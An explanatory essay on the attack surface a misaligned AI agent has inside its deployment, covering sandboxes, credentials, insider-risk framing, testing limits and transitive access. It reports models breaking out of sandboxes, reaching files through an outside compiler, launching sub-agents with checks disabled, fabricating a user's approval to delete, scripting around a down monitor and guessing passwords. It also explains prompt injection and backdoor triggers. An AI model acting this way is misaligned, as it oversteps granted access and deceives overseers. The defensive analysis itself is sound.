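# The attack surface a misaligned AI has inside its own deployment

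## What an attack surface is when the AI may be the attacker

In computer security, a system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker could get in, change something or take data out. Security teams have mostly mapped it with outsiders in mind. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, so that it can act as well as answer. To let it do its work, its operator gives it at the start some of the things an intruder would have to steal: passwords, a place to run programs and a connection to other machines.

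A misaligned AI pursues ends that its developer or operator did not intend. It can do damage anywhere it can reach in the course of its work, which may include networks, shared services, the code it writes, the people who rely on it and the systems that watch it. How far it can reach depends only partly on the model. RAND's guide *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk* points out that two systems with similar capabilities can carry different risks because their builders connected them to different things.

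### The basic terms, with one coding agent

A software company might use a coding agent to fix bugs. The agent can read the company's repository (the store of its source code), run programs, and install packages (bundles of other people's code that programmers build on).

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines an AI system's affordances as the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that its environment offers. It distinguishes these from permissions, which are authorisations to use them. For example, the company gave the coding agent permission to install packages. Installing one requires the machine to contact a server, often outside the company, and the downloaded code may then run with the agent's own rights. The agent can therefore send traffic to the outside world and run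 code that no colleague has read. Both are affordances because the deployment makes them possible, even though nobody listed either as a permission.

The standard definition of an attack surface, from the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter the system, affect it or extract data from it. This definition describes an attacker who starts outside the system. The coding agent is already inside the first machine, so entry mostly matters for the machines beyond it. Its attack surface is therefore close to a list of what the agent is able to do, examined for possible misuse.

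A trust boundary is a line between parts of a system that people trust to different degrees. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* includes among its examples the line between the public internet and a private network, and the line between two virtual machines. Calls that cross a trust boundary often need a check on who is calling and what the caller may do, and data that crosses it may need to be inspected or blocked. The coding agent has one boundary between its machine and the rest of the company's network, and another between the code it has written and the code the company ships to customers.

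Adam Shostack, who writes textbooks on threat modelling, has dropped the first word of the term. As he explains in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries*, some learners got stuck on what "trust" meant. He also notes that people use "boundary" for the place, for the policy that should hold there, and for the technical system that enforces the policy. These can come apart. A company can draw a line on a diagram and agree that nothing crosses it without ever setting up the firewall. (Shostack traces the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face partly to a failure to think through how the boundaries would work.)

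A sandbox is a kind of boundary, an isolated environment meant to confine the code that runs in it. One definition in NIST's glossary entry *Sandbox* comes from a 2000 bulletin and uses the example of a Java applet, a small program that a web page could run on a visitor's computer. Sandboxes have always been meant to let untrusted code do something useful while keeping it away from the file system and the network. Egress is the network traffic that leaves an environment and the routes it can take. The coding agent's sandbox needs at least one such route if its packages come from outside, and the operator must decide whether that route leads to a single server or to the whole internet.

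Least privilege means giving each user or program only the access its task needs. NIST's glossary entry *least privilege* covers both users and processes acting on their behalf, so it applies to an AI agent. Operators often break the rule for convenience. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, gives the example of a calendar bot with access to everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the user who asked. The equivalent for the coding agent would be a password to the live customer database, left on its machine because an engineer once needed it there.

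The security configuration is the actual settings that determine what the agent can reach, with which permissions, and under what monitoring. The control scheme is broader and covers the restrictions, monitoring, review and shutdown arrangements around a deployment. For the coding agent, it would include the sandbox, the record of every command, the engineer who reads each change before it is merged, and some way of stopping a run. The agent may be able to reach parts of the control scheme, in which case those parts also belong to the attack surface.

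### Asset, safeguard, attacker

A threat model is a structured account of what could go wrong in a system and who could cause it. An AI model can appear in a threat model as an asset, a control or a threat actor, according to *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (Brauchler, 2024), written for the security firm NCC Group.

A model treated as an asset has to be protected from theft and tampering. Microsoft lists machine learning models and their training data among a system's valuables, along with credit card data and military secrets. A model used as a safeguard (Brauchler's "control") helps protect the system. It might screen another model's inputs and outputs, or check an agent's next task against policy before the agent carries it out, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend. When a model is treated as a possible attacker, the other defences have to hold against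 it.

The same model can fill all of these roles at once. The software company's supplier doesn't want anyone to copy the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The company may use a second copy of the model to review code written by the first, which runs in a sandbox because nobody is entirely sure about it. Any reason to doubt the copy that wrote the code is also a reason to doubt a reviewer with identical weights, and an analysis that stops at the first two roles will miss this. Brauchler had little faith in model-based safeguards in any case, and said that none of the available ones were "foolproof, or even particularly strong".

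Brauchler's rule for the third role was that a system's designers should deny a language model access to anything they wouldn't give to a threat actor. Most of the argument for it concerned outsiders. Language models of the time didn't reliably separate data from instructions, so anyone who could put text in front of a model might be able to steer it, which exposed everything the model could access. But in one example, the danger came from the model itself. Brauchler imagined a factory where a model shuts down production when conditions threaten lives. Even without an outside attacker, a faulty or malicious model could leave the machines running and let someone die, or keep stopping them for no reason. For Brauchler, treating this model as a potential threat actor meant keeping it but adding fixed checks for conditions already known to be dangerous, and a failsafe that works even when the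 model has judged wrongly.

Later work separates two concerns that Brauchler mostly treated as one. In January 2026 the US government asked industry and researchers for advice on securing agents. Its request, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), sorts the new risks by origin. Some come from attacks on the model, either through its training data or through what it reads in use. Some come from backdoors deliberately placed in it. The rest can arise without any outsider, from "uncompromised models" whose behaviour still threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, for instance because they pursue misaligned objectives.

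The agencies' joint guidance followed in May 2026 and also gives goal misalignment its own heading, separate from malicious exploitation. Its position differs slightly from Brauchler's, because it compares an agent to an insider threat only when an outsider has compromised the agent. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo addressed to the US government that June, drops this condition and applies the comparison to misaligned models as such. In a little over two years, the idea moved from one security firm's design advice into official documents, and the grounds for it widened from the concern that someone may be steering the model to include the concern that the model may go wrong by itself.

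### Misalignment and planted instructions

Steering a model from outside is usually called prompt injection. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, describes a direct form, where a user types the malicious text, and an indirect form, where the text is in a web page, document or tool output that the agent reads while working. The coding agent could encounter the indirect form in a bug report or package documentation. A model steered this way has mistaken a stranger's text for an instruction from its operator, and it may still be aligned in the ordinary sense.

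A misaligned AI system can be a threat without any outside attacker. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of real-world incidents, defines misalignment as a difference between the AI system's goals and the intentions or interests of its developers or deployers. The study reserves "scheming" for the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, so misalignment need not involve concealment. It need not look sinister either. The joint guidance gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they cause reboots. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports a similar incident in Australia in August 2026, in which an assistant booking gym classes altered the booking system without approval and removed another customer from a waiting list.

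The use of "misaligned" varies between these documents. The Frontier Model Forum counts harmful actions as "misaligned agent actions" whether they result from prompt injection or from an agent's own errors. Separating these causes is more useful for a defender, because some defences work against only one of them. A filter trained to spot planted instructions doesn't help when nobody planted any. Neither does a design that tracks where each piece of data came from so that outside text can't pass for a command.

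Limits on access help whether the attacker is a person manipulating the agent or the agent itself. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs software patches can write to any part of the file system. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. If the agent deleted the logs for some reason of its own, it would use the same permission and cause the same loss, and the fix would still be to remove its write access to the logs. Similarly, the Frontier Model Forum notes that a successful injection may do little in a tightly sandboxed agent with few tools, but a great deal in one that can reach stored credentials and the whole file system.

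Defenses against prompt injection only partly overlap with defenses against a misaligned agent. Practitioners describe a "lethal trifecta" for agents, which the Forum's brief explains as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker who wants to steal data by indirect injection needs all three, so removing any one stops the attack. A misaligned agent doesn't need the untrusted content. Letting the coding agent read only vetted text would therefore address injection but not misalignment, while closing its egress routes would help with both.

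### Why defenders plan for a hostile agent

None of this assumes that present models are hostile. Pistillo and colleagues list behaviours researchers have seen in tests, including sabotage, blackmail and attempts to evade oversight, but caution that misbehaviour in a controlled adversarial test does not necessarily carry over to deployment. Brauchler concedes that models that attackers cannot reach "may rarely return overt malicious responses", and objects only to relying on them to be consistent.

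Security designers have long planned for the worst case. Microsoft tells them to list their assumptions and ask what happens if each one is false. Its examples include the assumptions that open-source dependencies contain no malicious code and that all authenticated users have benign intent. Asking what a malicious user could do doesn't accuse any user of malice. Microsoft's "assume breach" principle applies the same reasoning to the defences themselves, so each layer must still provide some protection after the others have failed. For a system that includes an AI agent, the list of assumptions to question should also include the assumption that the agent is on the designers' side.

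The agencies ask organisations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly". Assuming that agents are hostile is also safer, because defences that hold against a hostile agent will generally hold against a clumsy one, while the reverse isn't true. A clumsy agent will run into defences more or less at random, and a confirmation prompt or a daily backup will catch many of its mistakes. A hostile agent would go to the weakest point, and might delete the backup first.

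One objection is that this overstates the danger, and that the resulting restrictions make AI less useful. Some of the evidence comes from Stix and colleagues, who take the threat seriously. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system, but only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. The estimates started at about $30 billion, and nothing on that scale had happened by November 2025. The actual incidents were more like a coding AI wiping a production database against instructions, or a shopping agent buying something without asking. They class both as "deviations", which are limited in harm and easy to contain. Restrictions, meanwhile, affect ordinary use every day. The Frontier Model Forum points out that narrower scope can make agents less useful, and that permissions which expire after each task are poorly suited to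 recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from an inbox every morning.

The objection is partly fair. It is strongest against claims of catastrophe and much weaker at the scale of one company, where a wiped database may be bad enough. But it also requires a reliable estimate of how a given model will behave, which nobody can yet supply. Stix and colleagues found no consensus on which capabilities and propensities would lead to a loss of control, or at what thresholds, so they direct policymakers to deployment context, affordances and permissions, which people can act on now. Testing can't easily provide the estimate either, because agents may change their behaviour during evaluations, according to the joint guidance. Access is easier to examine. If the software company wants to know whether its coding agent can reach the customer database, an engineer can look up which passwords are on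 the machine and try the connection, though this won't show what the agent would do once connected.

Listing an agent's affordances is still difficult, because a list of permissions can leave some out, as the package example showed. Even a complete list wouldn't show how likely the agent is to misuse them, so the worst-case assumption settles only some decisions. The company would lose almost nothing by taking away a database password that the coding agent never uses, whatever it thinks of the agent's motives. But removing the agent's ability to install packages may make it much less useful, so for that decision the company needs some view of how likely the worst case is.

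## Whether to treat an AI agent as an insider or an outsider

Organisations defend themselves in different ways against outsiders and staff who may be hostile. Buck Shlegeris (2025), who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asks whether an AI agent is more like an outsider or a member of staff in *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*. The post is about agents that do engineering and research inside AI companies.

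A company like Facebook restricts its users with fixed, automated limits. The software shouldn't show someone a stranger's private messages, whatever they type into a new post. Amazon's cloud customers can run any code they like on a rented machine, but they still shouldn't be able to reach another customer's files. These limits don't depend on employees noticing a problem and reacting in time. Companies can set them because users need only a few kinds of access, and they have to because there are far too many users for staff to watch.

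Engineers at the same companies couldn't work under limits like these. Some of them need direct access to machines that hold user data, and the code they write will run there. So the companies have other people check what they do. A colleague reads new code before it goes live, and several engineers must approve a sensitive command. This takes labour, but there are far fewer engineers than users. Engineers also get fewer attempts, because a company that catches one trying to defeat its security can often fire them or have them arrested.

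Shlegeris describes a spectrum between treating an AI agent as an insider and treating it as an outsider. Security staff also use human judgement against outsiders when they investigate odd events in the hope of catching hackers. Companies often place fixed limits on insiders by giving engineers a set of known safe actions instead of unrestricted access to live machines.

### The hard parts of both

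Shlegeris argues that an agent that does an engineer's job will need something like an engineer's access. Access that wide leaves an attack surface too large for fixed limits to protect, so the company has to rely on review and joint approval instead. But those work best when there are few people to check, and agents may outnumber the staff much as users do. If one reviewer can keep up with five engineers, a company with 100 engineers needs 20 reviewers. With 10,000 agents working at a human pace, it would need 2,000, and it would need even more in practice because agents work faster than people.

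In this sense, AI combines the hard parts of both problems. Shlegeris doesn't think the situation is hopeless, since defenders have advantages too, but does think AI companies were preparing for the wrong problem. Their security staff often seemed to imagine agents as outsiders, working through small, carefully locked-down systems.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that agents need broad access to do useful work. If narrow access were enough, the number of agents would hardly matter, because a fixed limit that holds against ten users will usually hold against a million. Shlegeris was unsure whether agents need broad access and called the question very important to settle.

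### How much access a useful agent needs

One reply to Shlegeris's post suggested splitting the work between agents with different permissions. An agent that writes code could read part of the codebase, test its changes in a sandbox and propose them, but not merge them. Other agents would review the proposals, and others would guard sensitive data and release it only for a good reason. The commenter doubted that companies would stick to this, because one agent that does the whole job would be cheaper, easier to set up and probably better. Another commenter answered that human teams face the same temptation, since developers would ship features faster with full control of the live servers and the database, but most software companies still don't give it to them.

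Access could also change from task to task. A person who had to ask permission each time they repeated a step, a thousand times over, would quit. An agent wouldn't, so a company could grant it only the database rows and columns it needs for its current task. Kahn (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* that John "Four" Flynn, the company's vice president of security and privacy, favours a similar approach. Usually, an agent gets the same permissions as the employee it works for. Flynn expects that to stop working, because it may be unclear who that employee is in an automated workflow, and one agent may do tasks from several roles. Under Flynn's scheme, an agent might be allowed to open a database for one task and be refused minutes later for another.

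Somebody still has to decide what access each task requires. If people decide, the agents have to wait for them again. If the decision is based on the agent's own description of the task, the agent can ask for more than it needs. Flynn proposes a monitoring system that compares the agent's behaviour with what is normal for each task and cuts off access when the agent departs from it. Companies also handle insiders by judging their conduct, but here a machine would make the judgement.

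A commenter with a background in enterprise IT defended the security teams, saying they probably planned to strictly separate the machines that run the model from the tools it uses. A model doesn't gain control of a machine merely by running on it. If the tools are on other machines, any sign that the agent has affected the hardware it runs on deserves investigation, just as it would with an outside user. Large companies already separate access this way among their own staff. For example, an administrator who can enter most systems may have no access to the system that logs administrators' actions.

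The same agent can therefore be an outsider to one system and an insider to another. A fixed limit can keep the software company's coding agent away from the machines that run the model with little effect on its work, because fixing bugs never involves touching them. But the agent has to be able to change the repository to do its job. It is harder to separate the two kinds of system at an AI company, where an agent's work may include the software that runs the model.

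These replies weaken Shlegeris's claim but don't overturn it. No single agent needs an insider's access to everything at once. But the agents' combined access may still be broad, and where an agent has to change something, a fixed limit that allows good changes will often allow harmful ones too. One commenter guessed that a company could get at least 80% of the benefit with no more than 20% of the access, but nobody in the discussion had measured this.

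More recent statements from large companies mix the two approaches. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), proposes treating models as insider risks because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. But he also says the controls must sit outside the model, which is close to how companies treat outsiders. He takes this from a 1970s security principle that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. In *Securing the future of AI agents*, Google DeepMind's Shah and Flynn (2026) also compare an untrusted agent to a rogue employee already in the office. They keep sandboxes as a foundation and widen an agent's permissions in steps, as its behaviour justifies.

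### Insider programmes written for people

The US government's existing insider-risk programmes may well not cover an AI agent, even if the agent is partly an insider. Pistillo and colleagues reduce the official definitions of an insider to two elements. An insider has authorised access to something that matters, such as information, networks or personnel, and takes actions that can damage national security, intentionally or not.

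An insider threat need not be malicious and, as Pistillo and colleagues read the term, need not be human either. AI models already have the access of an insider. The US Department of War has put them on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil platform has passed 1.3 million users. Pistillo and colleagues' evidence of damage comes mostly from laboratory tests, including some in which models covertly tried to reach restricted tools. They also count mistakes, such as an accidental disclosure.

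Most existing insider-risk rules apply to "a person" or to "personnel", because officials wrote them when only humans could pose that risk. Pistillo and colleagues call this a coverage gap, and argue that it may make models a greater risk than staff, whom insider-risk programmes already cover. They want the government to adapt its approach to cleared employees, whom it vets continuously and monitors on classified networks. It would test a model adversarially in the setting where the model will work, then monitor it continuously, with further controls in case the model evades both the tests and the monitoring. Officials would also define in advance which behaviours disqualify a model from access.

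The memo's boldest claim is that the insider risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind. This is reasonable for the harm, since a leaked file is just as public whoever leaked it, but less convincing for the remedies. One established measure the memo lists is engaging with individuals who seem to be heading toward a damaging act, and it's hard to say what that would mean for a model.

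Martin and Mercer (2025), in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, go through the remedies in more detail. Paul Martin used to head the UK government's centre for protecting national infrastructure, and Sarah Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. For them, a human insider is someone who betrays an organisation's trust through conduct that could do harm, and the same definition fits an AI once "entity" replaces "person". ("Betrays" is a slightly odd word here, because they also count insiders who do harm unwittingly.)

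Some of their measures apply before an organisation grants trust, such as checking a candidate's identity, criminal record and work history. None of these checks transfers directly to AI, but a model card, in which a developer summarises a model's purpose and test results, could serve as a sort of CV. A body such as the UK AI Security Institute might one day keep records of wrongdoing by AI systems. Examining a model's training data may be the closest equivalent to checking whether a candidate has dubious associates.

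Measures that apply once an insider has access carry over more easily to AI. Companies already use software that flags unusual behaviour on a network or data leaving the company. Such measures matter because most known human insiders turned harmful only after they joined. Martin and Mercer think an AI could also change after deployment, because of new data, an upgrade that gets less scrutiny than the original, or repeated prompt edits by well-meaning developers. Its access may also grow. Employees often keep old permissions when they change roles, and an AI might persuade a manager to grant it new ones by saying that it can't do its work without them.

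Martin and Mercer call personnel security immature and somewhat neglected, with limited evidence behind many of its practices, and say that practitioners still struggle to find reliable early signs of a human insider. An organisation that applies these practices to its AI agents is relying on the same limited evidence.

### Where an agent differs from an employee

A company with 100 developers can fire the one who keeps pushing insecure code and lose 1% of the team. If 100 agents run on one model, any remedy has to affect all of them, as a commenter on Shlegeris's post observed. Disqualifying a model, as the Apollo memo proposes, could therefore halt a whole department's work, which gives managers a reason to put it off.

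Requiring several agents to approve an action is also a weaker safeguard when the agents are identical copies. Another commenter wrote that an accountant and an electrician would struggle to agree on a way to cheat their client, but would find it much easier if they shared a brain. For similar reasons, Nadella doesn't want any model to be responsible for verifying its own work, and Martin and Mercer suggest that models from different vendors check one another.

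An AI agent's speed removes another protection that works against human insiders. Needing a colleague's signature slows an engineer down, and it is hard to do major damage slowly. Kahn notes that agents might act far faster, and at greater scale, than any one rogue employee. A reviewer who reads the logs the next morning may still have time to stop the employee, but would probably be much too late to stop the agents.

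The risk of losing a job, a reputation and perhaps their freedom can deter an employee from stealing data. Martin and Mercer say it is unclear whether anyone can hold an AI accountable in a meaningful sense, and when they discuss deterrence they aim it at outsiders who might plant or recruit an AI. Human insiders are also easier to handle partly because they get few attempts, and losing deterrence removes that limit. If a company stops one run and then starts another copy with the same permissions, the new copy can try again, much as an outside hacker would.

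Some differences between AI agents and human insiders help defenders. Martin and Mercer point out that language models are endlessly patient and that testers can run many automated tests very quickly. Since copies of a model share their weights, what testers learn about one will often apply to the rest. A company can also examine its agents' work on a scale that few employees would tolerate. Google DeepMind has analysed a million coding-agent tasks with a prototype monitor that passes suspicious cases to people. Shah and Flynn report that most of the flagged events came from misinterpretation or overeagerness rather than hostile intent. Most AI systems also still can't do much in the physical world, whereas one of the famous human insiders in the Apollo memo kept documents at home and in a car.

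### Whether tests can find a dangerous insider in advance

Easy testing is useful only if the tests can identify dangerous models. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), a review of 116 papers, uses the term "agentic insider threat" for agents that act against human intent because training gave them subtly wrong goals, with no outside attacker involved. Chu describes such an agent as one that passes its safety evaluations, performs correctly while people are watching, and goes wrong in new conditions or at scale. Chu concludes that no evaluation before deployment can detect one, since "by definition, the agent behaves correctly under evaluation and diverges only in deployment".

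The conclusion that the tests don't catch these models follows mostly from Chu's definition, which includes only misaligned models that pass the tests. If we used "spy" only for people who pass vetting, we could prove in the same way that vetting never detects spies, however good the vetting was. A defender needs to know what share of misaligned models would pass the tests, which can't be worked out from a definition.

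The argument also conflates the evaluations a model has passed with every evaluation that anyone could devise. A model might pass this year's tests and fail a better one next year, before anybody deploys it. Chu's definition would then imply that it was never an agentic insider threat.

Suppose a company puts the chance that its model is misaligned at 10%. Suppose also that an aligned model always passes the test and a misaligned one passes 30% of the time. After a pass, the chance of misalignment falls to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.90), or about 3%. Chu's definition in effect raises the 30% to 100%, so a pass leaves the chance at 10%.

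In May 2026, testers gave Google's Gemini a honeypot evaluation, which offers a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. They found no unprompted scheming in a real internal deployment setting, according to eWeek's *Google DeepMind Roadmap Sets Security Controls for AI Agents*. Scheming or sabotage did appear in some tests where the prompts encouraged things like agency or hidden goals. The clean result should somewhat lower a defender's estimate of the chance that the model is scheming, by an amount that depends on how often a scheming model would have recognised the test. On Chu's definition, the result is no evidence against an agentic insider threat, because such a threat would also have produced it.

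Chu has better arguments elsewhere in the survey. One concerns dormant behaviour, which stays hidden in a model's weights until a particular trigger sets it off. Testers can't try the unlimited number of possible triggers, so Chu calls "exhaustive" detection before deployment intractable. This claim is weaker but much sounder. Testers might still find some triggers, or find signs of them by studying the model's inner workings, which Chu recommends. The main evidence is a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained triggers into models and found that standard safety training didn't remove them. Because the triggers were deliberate, the experiment can't show how often ordinary training produces anything similar.

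Chu's other argument is about drift, the gradual change in an agent with long-term memory as it works. Drift does limit testing, however the terms are defined, because no test can find a fault that doesn't exist yet.

Chu concludes that the burden should shift from testing before deployment to continuous monitoring afterwards. That makes sense for drift, which leaves a trail over many sessions. It doesn't work for dormant triggers because, as Chu explains, the logs contain nothing unusual until the trigger fires, and even then the response may look normal to anyone who doesn't know the trigger. For models with dormant triggers, tests and inspection before deployment may be the better chance of catching the problem, even though they will miss some cases.

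## How the security configuration decides what an AI can reach

After testing a model before deployment, a company is still unsure what it will do. What the model can reach depends on its settings, which can differ widely between deployments. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share one underlying model. Fable is open to anyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser versions of those safeguards, and organisations have to apply to use it.

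### One model in four settings

Suppose the software company's supplier trains one model, and people use it in four ways. Customers talk to it through a chat service without tools. The software company runs it as a coding agent in a sandbox. The supplier's own engineers use it as an internal agent with access like an employee's. Before release, the supplier's testers switch off its safeguards to measure how well it can break into computers. The table gives a plausible configuration for each use, though real configurations vary a lot.

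| Setting | Network | Credentials | Write access | Contact with people | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat service without tools | None | None | Only its own replies | The user in the conversation | Filters on requests and replies |
| Sandboxed coding agent | One package server | A key to one repository | Files in the sandbox, plus proposed changes to the code | The engineer who reviews its changes | A record of every command, and review before merging |
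| Internal engineering agent | Much of the company's network, often the internet too | Close to an employee's | Shared code, documents and running jobs | Colleagues, through chat and code review | Logs that monitors mostly check afterwards, with some commands blocked |
| Capability test, safeguards off | Only the test machines, by design | Test accounts, plus any others left within reach | Full control of the test machines | Nobody, by design | A full record, but no filter to stop an action |

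The chat service has the smallest attack surface. The model has no connections of its own, so it can affect only what people do with its answers. A user might run the model's code on a machine that holds all their files, but the model depends on the user for every step.

The internal agent has the widest reach. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judges that catastrophic harm is less likely to come from use outside the company than from use inside it, at least for misalignment that is already known or appears only in certain contexts. The report also treats sandboxing for training and evaluations separately from sandboxing for internal deployments, so a company that has secured one still has to secure the other.

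The capability test may depend heavily on a single barrier, the isolation of the test machines, even though it looks strict in the table. Testers remove the filters because a filter that blocks hacking would hide whether the model can hack. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports one such test, in which Anthropic had its models look for 1,829 software vulnerabilities that others had already published. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards disabled. Testers have sometimes left a connection from the test machines to the real internet open by mistake.

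A deployment can have more than one layer of isolation. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes a test of an earlier Anthropic model in which the sandboxed computer that the model controlled was separate from the system that ran the model and held its weights. The model got far enough out of the sandbox to email a researcher, but it showed no ability to reach its own weights or any of Anthropic's internal systems.

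Results from a test without safeguards don't describe the product customers use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that Anthropic tested the model as an agent without the extra protections it applies in production. In those tests, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A customer would also need to know how many of those requests the production safeguards would have stopped.

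Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a test of browser agents, with and without safeguards, in 110 environments that contained planted instructions. Each environment was attempted ten times. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, or 2.64%. None succeeded with the company's strongest protection, which screens what the agent reads and checks its actions before they run. The attacks came from outsiders, so the result doesn't show how well the same protection would work against a misaligned model. Checking the model's actions might still help in that case, but screening the incoming text wouldn't.

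In the same test, the configuration also determined which model did the work. When a filter flagged cyber or biology content, the system handed the session to an older model, and 21 of the 29 successful attacks came in these sessions. In a harder test of coding agents, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came through the older model. The safeguard against cyber and biology risks had made the system somewhat more vulnerable to attack. In Anthropic's broader audit of behaviour, Fable 5.1 with these handovers also scored slightly less aligned than the model by itself.

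### Permissions and credentials

A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a system who is calling. The permissions attached to it determine what the caller may do. An administrator who wants to know what an agent can do usually starts with its granted permissions, which are those assigned to its account. Its effective permissions are everything it can bring about, including what other programs will do at its request.

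In an evaluation that one of Anthropic's partners ran, Fable 5.1 could reach more than its testers realised. The partner put the model in a sandbox but gave it permission to compile code (turn source code into something a computer can run) using a compiler outside the sandbox. In one of thousands of trials, the model's code retrieved files from outside the sandbox that it should not have been able to read. In theory, the same gap could have let the model run any code there. The partner searched its earlier records, found that Fable 5 had done the same thing, and closed the gap.

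Anthropic rates the incident as low in severity, partly because the model hid nothing and altered nothing outside the evaluation. It concludes that the model used its tools expansively because nobody had told it the task's boundaries. That seems a fair judgement of the model, but a model with worse aims could have reached the same files through the same gap.

An agent's effective permissions also include those of any other agent it can start. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Fable 5.1, it found that in fewer than 0.001% of completions, the model planned to launch other agents with their permission checks turned off, although its own were on. In one case, the model was debugging a calendar connection, and a separate safeguard blocked the command. An administrator who checked only the first agent's settings would have found nothing wrong.

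RAND lists internal tools that trust a model's commands as a common failure of high-risk AI systems. It also says that most real-world failures start in the code that connects a model to everything else, rather than in the model. The compiler fits this description well.

RAND also lists shared credentials and missing audit trails among common failures. If five agents and two engineers share one key, the key needs every permission that any of them needs, so all seven have all of those permissions. The company can't tell from the logs which of them used the key. If one agent misbehaves, the company can't cancel its access without also cutting off the other six users. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* therefore recommends a unique token for each application, with only the privileges it needs. With AI agents, a company could go further and issue a token for each run, because many copies of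 the same model may be working at once.

Credentials also differ in how long they last. Suppose the coding agent needs to read the customer database for an hour, and an engineer gives it a key that is valid for 90 days. If the engineer forgets about the key, any agent that works on the same machine before it expires may find it and use it. A token that expired after an hour would be useless to agents that found it later.

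Short-lived credentials offer limited protection, because an agent can do a lot of damage in an hour and an expiry date achieves little if the agent can issue itself a new credential. The right to create credentials therefore needs at least as much protection as the credentials themselves. Anthropic ran into a version of this problem while training Mythos 5.1 to use ordinary desktop software. A small fraction of the tasks began at a login screen with no password supplied, and the training rewarded the model for guessing one or, in more extreme cases, for creating new keys to get past the login.

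### Why a written policy can differ from the running system

A company usually sets out an agent's access in a policy, but the settings in force determine what the agent can actually reach. The simplest reason the two differ is a configuration mistake. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes Anthropic's review of its own evaluations. In evaluations run inside Anthropic's sandbox tooling, the reviewers found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox boundary to reach off-limits outside resources. They did find that models had used various misconfigurations, none of which led to a compromise of outside systems. Anthropic has since moved its high-risk internal cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation. It also has pre-release models try to escape the underlying virtual machines so that it can find and fix weaknesses first.

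A safeguard may also work properly and still not cover every route to the model. Anthropic first deployed models with filters against help with biological weapons in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. Someone who knew only that the models had these filters would reasonably have assumed that they covered contractors too. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists another gap that the August 2026 report covers: "an instance of unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources".

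Sometimes the software checks for something weaker than the policy requires. In one case inside Anthropic, a destructive operation needed the user's explicit approval, and Fable 5.1 passed the check by quoting an approval to delete that the user had never written. The check evidently accepted the agent's account of what the user had said. A false quotation would not work if approval had to arrive through a channel that the agent can't write to. Anthropic found such circumventions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, and says that they served some version of the user's goal.

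Controls also break down. At Anthropic, a faulty security check blocked every command that Fable 5.1 gave to the version-control system, the software that tracks changes to code. The model tried to get a routine command past the check, and a second safeguard stopped it. In another case, while a classifier that reviews the agent's actions was out of service, a near-final version of the model wrote and saved a script to work around future outages. Both failures blocked ordinary work. Blocking is usually the safer way for a control to fail, but it can also lead an agent strongly disposed to finish its task to look for a workaround.

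Finally, a policy can improve while the systems it covers stay the same. The login screens got into Mythos 5.1's training partly because Anthropic had checked those environments with older, less capable models, which missed some of the loopholes. Anthropic later improved its checks but didn't apply them to environments it had already approved. When it audited them all, it found that around half of its computer-use environments either rewarded this kind of cheating or made it easy, and it removed those from future training runs until it could improve them.

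### Access through other services

Even if every setting matches the policy, an agent may reach systems it isn't directly connected to by going through an intermediate service. This is called transitive access. Fable 5.1 had a small amount of it through the compiler outside the partner's sandbox.

A larger, hypothetical version could arise at the software company. Its coding agent connects to a package service, which supplies the packages that the agent installs. The package service connects to the internet, where it gets new packages, and to the build system, which turns the company's source code into the finished product. The build system connects to a secrets store, which holds the passwords and keys for other systems. (A package service also figured in OpenAI's 2026 incident.)

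The agent can directly reach only one component, the package service. If it could take control of any service it reached and use that service's connections, it could go from the package service to the internet and the build system, and from the build system to the secrets store. In this worst case, it could reach four components. An engineer who looked only at the firewall rules for the agent's machine would see just the connection to the package service and might think the agent was well contained.

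| Connections in place | Components within reach in the worst case | Count |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | Package service, internet, build system, secrets store | 4 |
| All except the package service's internet link | Package service, build system, secrets store | 3 |
| All except the package service's build link | Package service, internet | 2 |
| All except both of those links | Package service | 1 |

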